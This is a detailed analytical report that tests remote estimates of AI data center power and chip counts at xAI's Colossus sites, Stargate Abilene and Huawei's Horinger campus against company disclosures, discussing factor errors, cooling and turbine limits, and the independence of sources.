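Adding up all the sources of power works better. Cleanview estimates that the remaining 12 turbines can supply 16.5 MW each, or 198 MW in total. With 300 MW from the grid, the site has about 500 MW, compared with the 476 MW of facility power calculated above. This total excludes the batteries because they only store energy. Their capacity is also uncertain, since Cleanview puts 119 Tesla battery units at roughly 120 MW, but its timeline puts 168 units in May 2025 at 324 MW, almost twice as much per unit.

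### A quarter of the cluster disappears for a few weeks

On September 17, 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e and from 340 to 268 MW. xAI was replacing the site's air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and the satellite image showed that some of the chillers were gone. Construction was still visible next to the new towers a month later. Epoch AI apparently counted only the chips that the site could cool at the time, as there is no sign that xAI had removed any.

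The estimate went back to 276,000 H100e on November 7. Epoch AI bases that date on an expectation that the third substation would start supplying the building in the fall. The next picture it describes is from February 11, 2026. By then all the chillers were disconnected or gone, the towers did all the cooling, and red cables connected the substation to the building. The site could therefore have recovered at any time between October 19 and February 11, a period of nearly four months.

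The site may not have lost any computing capacity. Chillers can remove more heat when the air outside is cooler, and xAI may have had spare units. A company would presumably try hard to avoid idling a quarter of its chips. When Epoch AI's compute estimate fell, its estimate of the site's capital cost also fell, from $12.9 billion to $10.2 billion, although switching chips off would not have recovered money xAI had already spent.

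The dip is a reasonable estimate of what xAI could run but a poor estimate of what it owned. Comparing the September estimate with the number of installed chips would have given a factor error of 0.76. SpaceX's own measure of installed capacity would not have shown the dip.

### Colossus 2: counting chillers before the filing

Colossus 2 is the best test of the three US sites because analysts published a power estimate well before SpaceX disclosed its figures. On September 16, 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported counting 119 air-cooled chillers in a picture from August 22. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, which they concluded was enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in a picture from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW.

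Over eight months later, SpaceX disclosed that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200s and about 210 MW of compute power. The power estimate appears to be 5% too low, and the estimated chip count appears to match the disclosed figure.

The agreement on power is less close once the units match. As with Colossus 1, 210 MW of server power corresponds to 239 MW of IT power, and cooling equipment has to remove the heat from all of it:

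| What the 200 MW means | Estimated IT power | Factor error against 239 MW |
|---|---|---|
| IT power that the chillers can support | 200 MW | 0.84 |
| Total cooling capacity, with a cooling overhead of 1.2 | 167 MW | 0.70 |

Epoch AI writes that the chillers "could support 200 MW", which fits the first row. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write of "cooling capacity", which fits the second. A factor error of 0.84 is well within Epoch AI's usual range, and 0.70 is just outside it.

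xAI may have added chillers between the count and the day the cluster came online, which would make the estimates look worse than they were. Epoch AI believes that the cluster was in place by October 19, six weeks after its count. It's also possible that each chiller was simply larger than the analysts thought. They assumed about 1.7 MW per unit. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, 121 chillers would have needed to provide about 2.4 MW each, well within what manufacturers offer.

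The exact match on chip count is more suspicious. Dividing 200 MW by 110,000 chips gives 1.82 kilowatts per chip, or 131 kilowatts for a rack of 72. That is almost exactly what the racks need, which leaves nothing for network switches outside the racks or for the building's other heat. Epoch AI's formula uses 2,088 watts of IT power per GPU, so it would have given 96,000 chips for 200 MW of IT power, or 80,000 if the 200 MW was total cooling capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues seem to have got the right answer because they both underestimated the cooling and left out the overheads.

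Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues may also have already known the GPU count. 404 Media quotes a note in which Epoch AI bases a figure of 110,000 GPUs at one of xAI's sites partly on earlier tweets from Musk. If those tweets were about Colossus 2, the number was public before SpaceX's filing, and possibly before August 22. Ontiveros and colleagues were following Musk's posts, because they cite one that shows racks at the site in July. No firm evidence shows when the figure of 110,000 first became public, so the match isn't a clean test of a chip count.

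The chiller count is better evidence because analysts could count the 119 chillers without relying on Musk, and the 200 MW estimate was published long before SpaceX's figure of 210 MW. Still, an analyst who already expected 110,000 GB200s might have been less inclined to question a capacity per chiller that produced the expected total. Converting power to chips also required knowing the chip model. If the analysts had assumed H100s, 200 MW of IT power would have given 141,000 H100e, about half of the 278,000 that Epoch AI now lists for the cluster.

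### How SpaceX gets to 1.0 gigawatt

SpaceX says that the two sites together provide "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power" and that its installed capacity had reached 1.0 GW by March 31, 2026. It also describes four groups of chips: 100,000 H100s at 130 MW, 110,000 GB200s at 210 MW, 110,000 GB300s at 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s at over 400 MW.

These four add up to 960 MW, which rounds nicely to 1.0 GW. But this can't be the right way to reach the total. It leaves out the other 130,000 chips at Colossus 1, and it includes all of an expansion that SpaceX, on June 1, still expected to become "fully operational" in the future. A more complete sum looks like this:

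| Chips | Server power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: first 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | Disclosed |
| Colossus 1: 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 H200s | 130 MW | Calculated |
| Colossus 1: 30,000 GB200s | 57 MW | Calculated |
| Colossus 2: 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | Disclosed |
| Colossus 2: 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | Disclosed |
| Subtotal | 747 MW | |
| Colossus 2: expansion by at least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | Disclosed as a plan |
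| Total | Over 1,147 MW | |

The true figure for March 31 falls between the subtotal and the total. If "1.0 GW" means anything from 0.95 to 1.05 GW, 200 to 300 MW of the expansion was already installed, or roughly 100,000 to 150,000 GB300s.

An earlier, confidential draft of the filing supports this reading. In it, SpaceX gave the combined capacity as "over 0.7 gigawatts", which fits the subtotal of 747 MW. Most of the draft's operating figures are for December 31, 2025. The capacity figure is undated, but the increase from 0.7 to 1.0 GW makes sense if xAI installed part of the expansion between the two versions.

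If the two sites together had 1.0 GW of server power on March 31 and Colossus 1 had 317 MW of it, Colossus 2 had about 683 MW, or 779 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 490 MW for April 6, because it matched that day's picture to the GB200s and the first 110,000 GB300s. If the aim was to estimate installed capacity, the factor error is 0.63, and the estimate misses over a third of the site's capacity. Epoch AI may still be right about what was running, since chips can sit in their racks for weeks before they have power and cooling.

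The draft also allows an unusual test of spending-based estimates. SpaceX put data center construction for the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, or $1.16 billion for 430 MW, compared with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $12 billion of construction per gigawatt of IT power, so an analyst who knew only the construction budget would have estimated 97 MW, a fifth of the 490 MW that these clusters need. xAI saved money by starting with an existing warehouse, and SpaceX may have left some power equipment out of the figure. The June filing says only that costs are "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

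### The gigawatt announcement of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI saw about 350 MW of cooling capacity, too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (which include the GB200 and GB300) at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

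SpaceX's filing helps to settle this. In it, SpaceX says it brought the GB200s online in 91 days and the first GB300s in 64 days, but doesn't say when it started counting or when the clusters came online. If Epoch AI is right that the cluster came online around October 19, 2025, the 91 days can't have started with the purchase of the warehouse on March 7, 226 days earlier. They could have started in July, when the first racks were in place. If the 64 days then followed immediately, the GB300s came online in late December, just in time for Musk's announcement. If the 64 days started later, only the GB200s were running when he made it.

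| | Only the GB200s running | GB200s and first GB300s running |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 110,000 | 220,000 |
| Server power | 210 MW | 430 MW |
| IT power | 239 MW | 490 MW |
| Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 335 MW | 686 MW |
| Musk's 1 GW divided by facility power | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Musk's figure was too high in both cases, even if we generously assume he meant facility power. It looks like a figure for the planned site. At 1.9 to 2.0 kilowatts each, 550,000 chips would need about 1.05 to 1.1 GW, but SpaceX's numbers imply that at most 40% of them were running.

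The claim could be true if it refers to facility power at both Colossus sites. SpaceX's glossary describes the Colossus 2 data centers as "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", which could also include Colossus 1. With all 747 MW of server power at both sites, facility power would be about 1.2 GW. But this requires counting cooling, including Colossus 1 even though Musk's post mentioned only Colossus 2, and assuming that the GB300s were already running.

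Epoch AI's 350 MW figure should be scored as an upper limit on the load rather than an estimate of it, because it refers to cooling capacity.

If only the GB200s were running, Epoch AI's cooling limit was correct and there was cooling to spare. If the first GB300s were running too, the site needed at least 490 MW of cooling at full load, so the limit was too low by a factor of 1.4 or more. The limit may have been that far off, or the chips may have been running below full power, as they usually do. At 70% of capacity, the two clusters together would have used 343 MW of IT power, just under the limit.

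Epoch AI's upper limit is imprecise, but it is low enough to rule out 1 GW whether Musk meant facility power or IT power. The site would have needed at least 714 MW of cooling for 1 GW of facility power, about twice what Epoch AI saw, and nearly three times what it saw for 1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's cooling model could theoretically be off by a factor of 2, but its researchers had never seen an error that large in correctly identified equipment.

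Misreading the equipment was the more serious risk. Epoch AI describes a January 13 picture in which a new array of dry coolers looked almost complete and two similar arrays were under construction. If the finished part of the new array was already working and Epoch AI hadn't counted it, the limit would have been too low.

Turbine capacity sets a second limit on the site's power, independent of cooling. Colossus 2 had no utility power, so turbines had to supply all its electricity. Cleanview lists 27 turbines totaling 495 MW at the Southaven power plant in late 2025, and the next additions in its timeline are from March 2026. Batteries can cover short peaks but can't keep a data center running for long. The site therefore couldn't have sustained close to 1 GW in January, and running both clusters at full power would have been difficult.

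Turbines were a poor basis for estimating the size of Colossus 1 because grid power was replacing them. With no grid power at Colossus 2, turbines there were about as useful for the estimate as the cooling equipment.

### Spring and summer 2026

Counts of the Southaven turbines differ a lot, mostly because the number was growing. The groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33, according to Cleanview. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, from the time of the lawsuit, gives "nearly 30". Mississippi's environmental regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, totaling about 1.3 GW. An outdated count could easily halve an estimate of the site's power.

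Epoch AI lists 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 for June 15. This is the sum of SpaceX's figures of 210, 220 and 400 MW plus the usual 14%, so comparing it with those figures doesn't test a remote estimate. Epoch AI also reports results from its other methods, which indicate that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power (90% of the listed figure) and the turbines about 900 MW (95%).

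Epoch AI takes this as confirmation that xAI completed the expansion on time. It could equally mean that the expansion wasn't quite finished, since SpaceX had described it as a future step only two weeks earlier. If it was finished, the cooling estimate was too low again, as in September 2025. The two factor errors, 0.84 and 0.90, have a geometric mean of 0.87. Epoch AI's projection for February 2027 has the same gap, with about 1,390 MW of cooling for 1,531 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI suggests mobile coolers could close. Two readings and a projection at one site aren't enough to establish a bias, but all three point in the same direction, which matters because Epoch AI uses Colossus 2 as a yardstick for Chinese sites.

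Chip counts based on public claims were less accurate. In May 2026, Cleanview still put Colossus 2 at roughly 550,000 GPUs. SpaceX's figures add up to 220,000 without the expansion and 440,000 with all of it, although the "at least" in those figures means the larger total could be higher.

Epoch AI's forecast that the site would reach 1 GW in May seems to have been about right. Its later figures imply 686 MW of facility power on April 6 and 1,324 MW on June 15, and a straight line between them crosses 1 GW around May 10. But this check relies on Epoch AI's own estimates. SpaceX's measure of installed chips implies that facility power was already between 935 and 1,090 MW on March 31, depending on the PUE. Musk's April date for 1.5 GW was clearly too early, as Epoch AI now expects the site to have that much IT power in February 2027.

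Neither site has precise ground-truth dates, because SpaceX discloses how long the work took but not when it ended. Epoch AI adds some uncertainty in its comparison of construction speeds by dating each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it. If the analysts are otherwise unbiased, these dates will tend to be too early.

### The scores

The table uses IT power where possible and converts SpaceX's server power with the 14% allowance. "Out-of-sample" means the disclosure neither informed the estimate nor was public when the analysts made it.

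| Test | Estimate | Disclosure | Factor error | Out-of-sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, power from cooling | 200–500 MW, midpoint 316 MW | 300 MW of grid supply | 1.05 at the midpoint | No, the 300 MW was already public |
| Colossus 1, third substation | 150 MW | 150 MW requested | 1.00 | No, the request was already public |
| Colossus 1, power from chip count | 340 MW | 361 MW, calculated from the filing | 0.94 | Partly, but it tests only power per chip |
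| Colossus 1, chip count | 230,000 | Over 220,000 | At most 1.05 | No, the estimate repeats Musk's figure |
| Colossus 2, power from chillers, September 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW | 0.84, or 0.70 if the estimate is total cooling capacity | Probably |
| Colossus 2, chip count, September 2025 | 110,000 | 110,000 | 1.00 | Unclear, Musk may already have given the number |
| Colossus 2, upper limit from cooling, January 2026 | 350 MW | 239 or 490 MW, depending on the GB300s | Limit holds at 239 MW, but is too low for 490 MW at full load | Yes |
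| Colossus 2, installed power, April 2026 | 490 MW | 779 MW, calculated from the filing | 0.63 | No, the estimate uses the filing |
| Colossus 2, power from cooling, June 2026 | 850 MW | 946 MW, partly a plan | 0.90 | No, the filing was already public |

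## Stargate Abilene: what agreement between sources proves

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program run by OpenAI with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Its first campus is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 and planned eight buildings of about the same size. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, lists 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e.

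Many published figures for this campus agree closely. How much that agreement is worth depends on where the figures come from.

### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW as the "most trustworthy and consistent". Its documentation gives only the types of estimate used. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from the cooling model and the chip formula. Epoch chose the figure by judgment rather than by averaging, since the middle of the range is about 165 MW.

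Several calculations from public figures give almost the same number. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives 1.2 GW for the campus, up to 50,000 GPUs per building, and 206 MW coming online in 2025, when Crusoe expected to open the first two buildings. Epoch AI's page lists two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW. The table uses Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, and its four calculations may not be the ones Epoch AI used.

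| Starting point | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Campus capacity | 1,200 MW / 8 | 150 MW |
| First two buildings | 206 MW / 2 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| GPUs per building | 50,000 × 2,088 W × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) / 8 | 150 MW |

The second row assumes that the 206 MW is IT power, which Crusoe doesn't specify. The buildings' floor areas support this assumption. The first two buildings cover 980,000 square feet together, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), and the third covers about 485,000, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025). Eight buildings of that size at 103 MW each would total 824 MW, well below 1.2 GW, so the 206 MW and 1.2 GW figures probably measure different things.

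Epoch AI's 147 MW may come from a similar calculation. An earlier version of the same page, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), listed 421 MW of IT power for four buildings, or about 105 MW each. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 147 MW.

If the PUE is wrong, the second and third rows are both wrong. Crusoe designs its data centers for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, which would give 124 to 134 MW per building, less than the lowest of Epoch AI's six estimates. Peak PUE should be higher than the average, but Crusoe's figure doesn't show how much higher.

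### Crusoe's power against Crusoe's chips

Dividing 824 MW among eight buildings gives each 103 MW of IT power. At 2,088 watts per B200, that could power 49,300 chips per building and 395,000 across the campus. Crusoe's design figures are 50,000 per building and 400,000 for the campus, so the factor error is 0.99.

This close agreement doesn't test remote estimation. The 103 MW is half of Crusoe's 206 MW, and Epoch AI notes that it matches a per-building figure Crusoe had reported earlier. Epoch AI's compute estimate also uses Crusoe's chip count. According to a note in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the estimate for Abilene uses Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GPUs per building, while Epoch AI estimated computing capacity at the other Stargate sites from their power.

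The calculation therefore compares two numbers from the same company. It shows that they are compatible, at 2,060 watts per GPU, and that Epoch AI's 2,088 watts is realistic. This is modest evidence, because Epoch AI took its overhead from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 rack, and Crusoe's engineers presumably designed the buildings around the same rack.

The chip figure also needs interpretation. Crusoe wrote that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", which is as ambiguous as Musk's 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1. Only single GPUs fit into 103 MW, since 50,000 superchips would need 209 MW and 50,000 racks far more. But this interpretation relies on the power figure, so an analyst can't then use the chip figure to confirm the power.

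Crusoe's design also changed. insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center, Then Expand at 1.2 GW* (2024) reported up to 100,000 GPUs per building, twice the later number. At 103 MW per building, each GPU would have had about 1,030 watts of IT power, too little even for an H100.

### Oracle's delivery numbers

Oracle's figures offer a better check because Oracle owns the chips and knows how many it has delivered. On its September 2026 earnings call, Oracle said it had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August. It had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW and 75% of the total capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. In June, Oracle had put the share at 42%. If the 131,000 GPUs account for the increase of 33 percentage points, the whole campus has room for about 397,000, or 49,600 per building.

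The dates don't line up perfectly. Oracle gave the 42% figure about ten days into the quarter, so it may already include some of the 131,000 GPUs, in which case the true total is lower. But adding up deliveries gives a similar answer:

- Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 GPUs by its December 2025 call, according to Converge Digest.
- It delivered about 69,000 from March to May 2026, since the 131,000 were 1.9 times as many.
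- With the 131,000, the total is 296,000, compared with 300,000 in Crusoe's design for six buildings.

This sum leaves out any deliveries between December and February, so the actual number could be higher.

Oracle apparently filled the buildings about as fully as the design specified. This largely settles how full they are, which satellite pictures could not have done.

The 618 MW figure deserves less weight than the GPU deliveries. It is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW, which is unlikely for a meter reading, so Oracle probably reported the capacity stated in its contract.

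### Six sources can be fewer than two measurements

Two estimates are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Estimates from separate documents may not be independent. A developer decides early how much power each building needs, then uses that figure in permit applications, announcements and requests for substations. If it later installs less capacity, those documents will still agree with each other.

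Abilene's 200 MW substation dates from 2022, before work on the AI buildings began, and Fortune (2026) reports that developers originally planned the site for cryptocurrency mining. The available grid power may therefore have helped set the size of the first phase. In that case, the substation's capacity and Crusoe's 206 MW figure still wouldn't be independent.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst averages n estimates, each within a factor f of the true value 80% of the time, and a share s of the variance of their errors is common to all of them. Averaging reduces only the rest:

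(ln F)² = (ln f)² × (s + (1 − s)/n)

F is the 80% factor for the average, again assuming bell curves on a logarithmic scale. With six estimates and f = 1.4, the results are:

| Shared part of the variance | 80% factor for the average | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.2 |
| All | 1.40 | 1 |

If half the variance is shared, even a thousand sources would only reduce the factor to 1.27. The share for Abilene is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the spread of the six estimates, because a shared error moves them all in the same direction. They would agree just as closely if all six were 20% too high.

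Analysts can also create agreement by choosing which sources to keep. The state filing for Building 3 gives an estimated cost of $292 million. At Epoch AI's $12 billion of construction per gigawatt, that would pay for 24 MW, less than a quarter of the building's IT power. Leaving this figure out is reasonable, since the filing probably doesn't cover all the electrical and cooling equipment, but dropping figures because they look wrong makes the sources seem to agree more than they do.

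Agreement between sources supports an estimate only if some of them would differ if the estimate were wrong. If Oracle had put only 30,000 GPUs in each building, the permits, the substations, Crusoe's report and the chillers outside could all be the same, and only the delivery numbers would differ. If Crusoe had installed cooling for just 70 MW per building, a chiller count could reveal the shortfall, while the planning documents would still indicate 103 MW. So the chiller count is probably the most useful check on power, though it is imprecise. It would be less useful if Epoch AI had tuned its cooling model on Abilene.

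### A 360-megawatt gas plant

Crusoe built a 360 MW gas plant on the campus, according to the permit documents used for Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) lists five Titan 350 turbines and five GE LM2500s for the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. The commission rates the GE turbines at 34.1 MW each, which leaves about 38 MW of the 360 MW total for each Titan.

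The plant's 360 MW capacity is a poor estimate of the site's load. Each building needs up to 147 MW, so the capacity is 22% above the maximum load of the first two buildings (294 MW), while the maximum load of all eight (1,176 MW) is 3.3 times the capacity.

Accounts of the plant's purpose also differ. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the campus to rely on gas at first and connect to the grid later. Crusoe says that the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid and that the plant will "ultimately" provide backup power. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* includes a thermal image from late March 2026 that shows one of the ten turbines running. If the others were off, the plant was supplying at most 38 MW to a site with 206 MW of IT power in use, so most of the electricity must have come from the grid. That fits Crusoe's account, although one image can't show how the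 plant normally runs. The application to burn diesel in the GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year also suggests a backup role.

The site may still have needed gas power at times. Epoch AI considers the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but their peak facility power is 94 MW higher. The substation could supply about 68% of that peak, which is a typical average load. At full load, gas turbines would have had to cover the difference until the larger substation was ready.

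Turbine orders also come close to the campus's 1.2 GW, but with so many round numbers reported, the match could be chance. Crusoe ordered 29 GE turbines with a total capacity of nearly 1 GW. Cleanview adds 180 MW of Titan turbines and, noting that the sum is close to the campus's capacity, suggests that most or all of the turbines could be for Abilene. But the permit file lists only five of the GE turbines, and Crusoe has since announced a separate 900 MW plant for the site next door.

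### When the buildings came into use

Epoch AI has moved several of its dates for Abilene as new evidence came in.

| Buildings | Epoch AI's earlier date | Epoch AI's current date | Company statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | Crusoe: first phase live on September 30 |
| 2 | September 26, 2025 | December 24, 2025 | Crusoe: first phase live on September 30 |
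| 3 and 4 | April 1, 2026 | May 23, 2026 | Oracle: 42% of the campus delivered by June 10 |
| 5 and 6 | – | September 10, 2026 | Oracle: six buildings delivered by September 10 |
| 7 and 8 | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 | No date given in September |

In November 2025, Epoch AI described the first two buildings as "likely fully operational" in an image from September 26, but it has since changed its reading of Building 2. It now points out that the same image shows trucks and construction equipment still at Building 2, while many cars are neatly parked at Building 1. Crusoe's announcement may have encouraged the first reading, since the first phase consists of both buildings. Epoch AI's new date for Building 2 comes from a state filing on the data halls and may be a little late. By early December, Oracle had already delivered nearly enough GPUs for two buildings.

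Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, three days after the completion date in Building 3's state filing. In its April 17 report, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI lowered its count back to two. Epoch AI had read the outside of the buildings correctly, but its estimate of capacity in use was too high by a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes a March 9 post that could have prevented the error, in which Oracle described two buildings as "completely operational".

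The revised date of May 23 was probably also too early. Four buildings are half the campus, and Oracle had delivered only 42% by June 10. If deliveries continued steadily to 75% on September 10, they passed 50% around July 2, almost six weeks after Epoch AI's date. In June, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that Buildings 3 and 4 still weren't online. This is consistent with Oracle's 42% if some data halls were ready but neither building was finished.

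Oracle's own short-term forecast was more accurate. In June the company expected to deliver another 35% of the campus within three months, according to The Next Web, and it delivered 33%.

Epoch AI estimates by analogy when Buildings 7 and 8 start operating. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that Building 3 started operating seven months later, in April. But the same page now gives May 23 as Building 3's start date. By the same analogy, Building 8 would then start in mid-November, or in late December if Building 3 started in early July. The "current" 824 MW is therefore a projection, and Oracle's last figure is 618 MW.

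Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's timeline stays at 206 MW through that period. That figure is right for capacity, but it would overstate how much computing OpenAI did.

### The right building, the wrong user

In November 2025, Crusoe began clearing land next to the campus, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. The plan was to expand the site to 2.1 GW for OpenAI and Oracle. An analyst who looked at pictures of the site that winter could have correctly concluded that Crusoe was building another large AI data center, and would have had good reason to name OpenAI as the user.

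That would have been wrong by spring. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported in March that the two companies had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and that Meta was considering the site. Oracle called media reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". On March 27, Crusoe and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would take the site, with two buildings and the 900 MW power plant.

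Satellites couldn't have detected this change, because clearing land looks the same for any tenant. Yet it matters more than most errors in power or chip count. Epoch AI projects 1,481,000 H100e for the two new buildings. Even if every physical estimate were correct, anyone who still assigned those buildings to OpenAI would expect the company to have 2.5 million H100e in Abilene instead of about 1 million.

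An analyst can trace the site's permits and state filings to its developer, Crusoe, but not to the company that will use the chips. The air permit file gives the site's name as Longhorn Data Center and its owner as Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, and the contacts listed work for Crusoe. Crusoe's application for more on-site generation, also filed with the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, uses the same site name. The state filing for Building 3 calls the building "Project Plaid".

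The evidence about who uses the original eight buildings is much stronger. On the September call, Oracle said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been trained at Abilene. This confirms that OpenAI used the site, but not that it uses every chip there. Oracle says it continually reallocates capacity between customers across its cloud business, so the campus's capacity is only an upper limit on what OpenAI has in Abilene.

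## Applying the method to China: Huawei's Horinger data center

An error rate from one group of sites applies to another only if the two groups are alike in whatever causes the errors, though they can differ in every other way. If blurry pictures caused all the errors, the rate would hold in any country that the same satellites photograph, but if the errors come from how much spare cooling American companies install, it holds only for companies that install similar amounts.

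The best US test, at Colossus 2, involved air-cooled chillers. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in the Inner Mongolian city of Hohhot, has cooling towers as well as chillers on its roofs. The main public check on estimates from cooling towers is Google's permit in Omaha, which can be used to test estimates of cooling capacity but not of IT power.

The two countries also face different shortages. At Colossus and Hyperion, the companies had buildings before they had enough electricity, so they had a strong incentive to fill a building once it had power. Everlyn and colleagues describe Chinese builders as largely free of power constraints but short of chips because of export restrictions. A Chinese building may therefore have power and cooling before it has chips, which makes megawatts weaker evidence of computing capacity there.

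### What carries over, link by link

| Step | What is different in China | How well US accuracy carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Find the site | Most primary sources are in Chinese, and many owners publish little | Poorly |
| Identify equipment | Cooling units look familiar, but substations are often indoors | Well for cooling |
| Estimate megawatts | The physics is the same, but permits are scarce and local design habits are untested | Partly |
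| Infer the chip type | Domestic, legally imported and smuggled chips are all possible | Poorly |
| Compute the chip count | Power per chip is uncertain, and racks may be partly empty | Poorly |
| Convert to H100e | Ratings rely on Huawei's disclosures | Partly |
| Date the start of operation | Fans and vapor are just as visible, but fewer outside parties confirm dates | Partly |

The physics of cooling carries over best. A tower with the same fans, water flow and weather removes the same amount of heat in Inner Mongolia as in Nebraska. But the weather and the owner's choices may differ. If an owner in a cold, dry place installs fewer towers for the same load, a cooling model tuned mostly on US sites will underestimate the load.

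Chinese data centers seem to resemble US ones, at least at Huawei. Huawei's manual for its modular data centers shows data halls, cooling towers, diesel generators and outdoor power modules, all of which an analyst would recognize from US sites. The manual also lists racks of 50, 70 or 132 kilowatts. Two halls of equal size could therefore differ in power by a factor of 2.6, so floor area is as poor a guide to power in China as it is in the US.

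The rating of Huawei's chips is one of the less worrying steps. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs at 300 petaflops of 16-bit performance, or about 0.78 petaflops per chip. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) Doubling this for 8-bit numbers gives about 1.56 petaflops, or 0.79 H100e, close to the 0.76 that Cottier and Bye use. Both figures probably come from Huawei's own specifications, though, so they could share an error.

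### From 286 megawatts to 81,000 H100e

The Horinger campus has three zones, called West, South and North. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution pictures of all three but excluded the North zone because it has little cooling. One of the two northern buildings they show has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the other has no visible cooling. These buildings therefore probably hold few powerful AI chips, and the estimate leaves out any they do hold.

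That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West and two in the South. The cooling model gave a combined 286 MW of IT power for the four. According to Huawei's documentation, the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large models. This supports treating the densely cooled buildings as AI data centers.

The next step was to determine which buildings were running. The table shows the dates, power and compute from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

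| Building | Zone | In use from | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | Moving fans, later vapor | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | Moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice | 46 MW | 23,000 |

Chinese paperwork can be useful even where permits are scarce. For example, a local government announced a "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 around September 23, 2026, and Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers.

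The power figures in the table add up to 216 MW instead of 286 MW because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area. The three buildings already in use have 170 MW after this discount and about 225 MW before it. "IT power" at Horinger therefore means the capacity behind racks that Epoch AI believes are occupied, so the 170 MW isn't comparable to the capacity of a full US building.

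Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. This gave a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs in Building 1 and only 910Cs in the other buildings. They estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are running, which they convert to 81,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

### How much the occupancy discount matters

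Without the discount, the three buildings would hold about 150,000 chips, or 107,000 H100e, and all four buildings would have room for about 138,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. If Horinger's racks were full, the ratio would be less than 11.

The 76% is an average for a whole district, not a figure for Huawei's AI buildings, and such averages can hide large differences. VNET (2026), a data center landlord listed on Nasdaq, reported that customers were using 70% of its capacity for large tenants at the end of 2025, with 93% in use at the data centers it calls mature and 32% at those it calls "ramp-up". Some gap was inevitable because VNET defines a mature site as one with at least 80% in use, but the split still means that few of its data centers may be close to the average.

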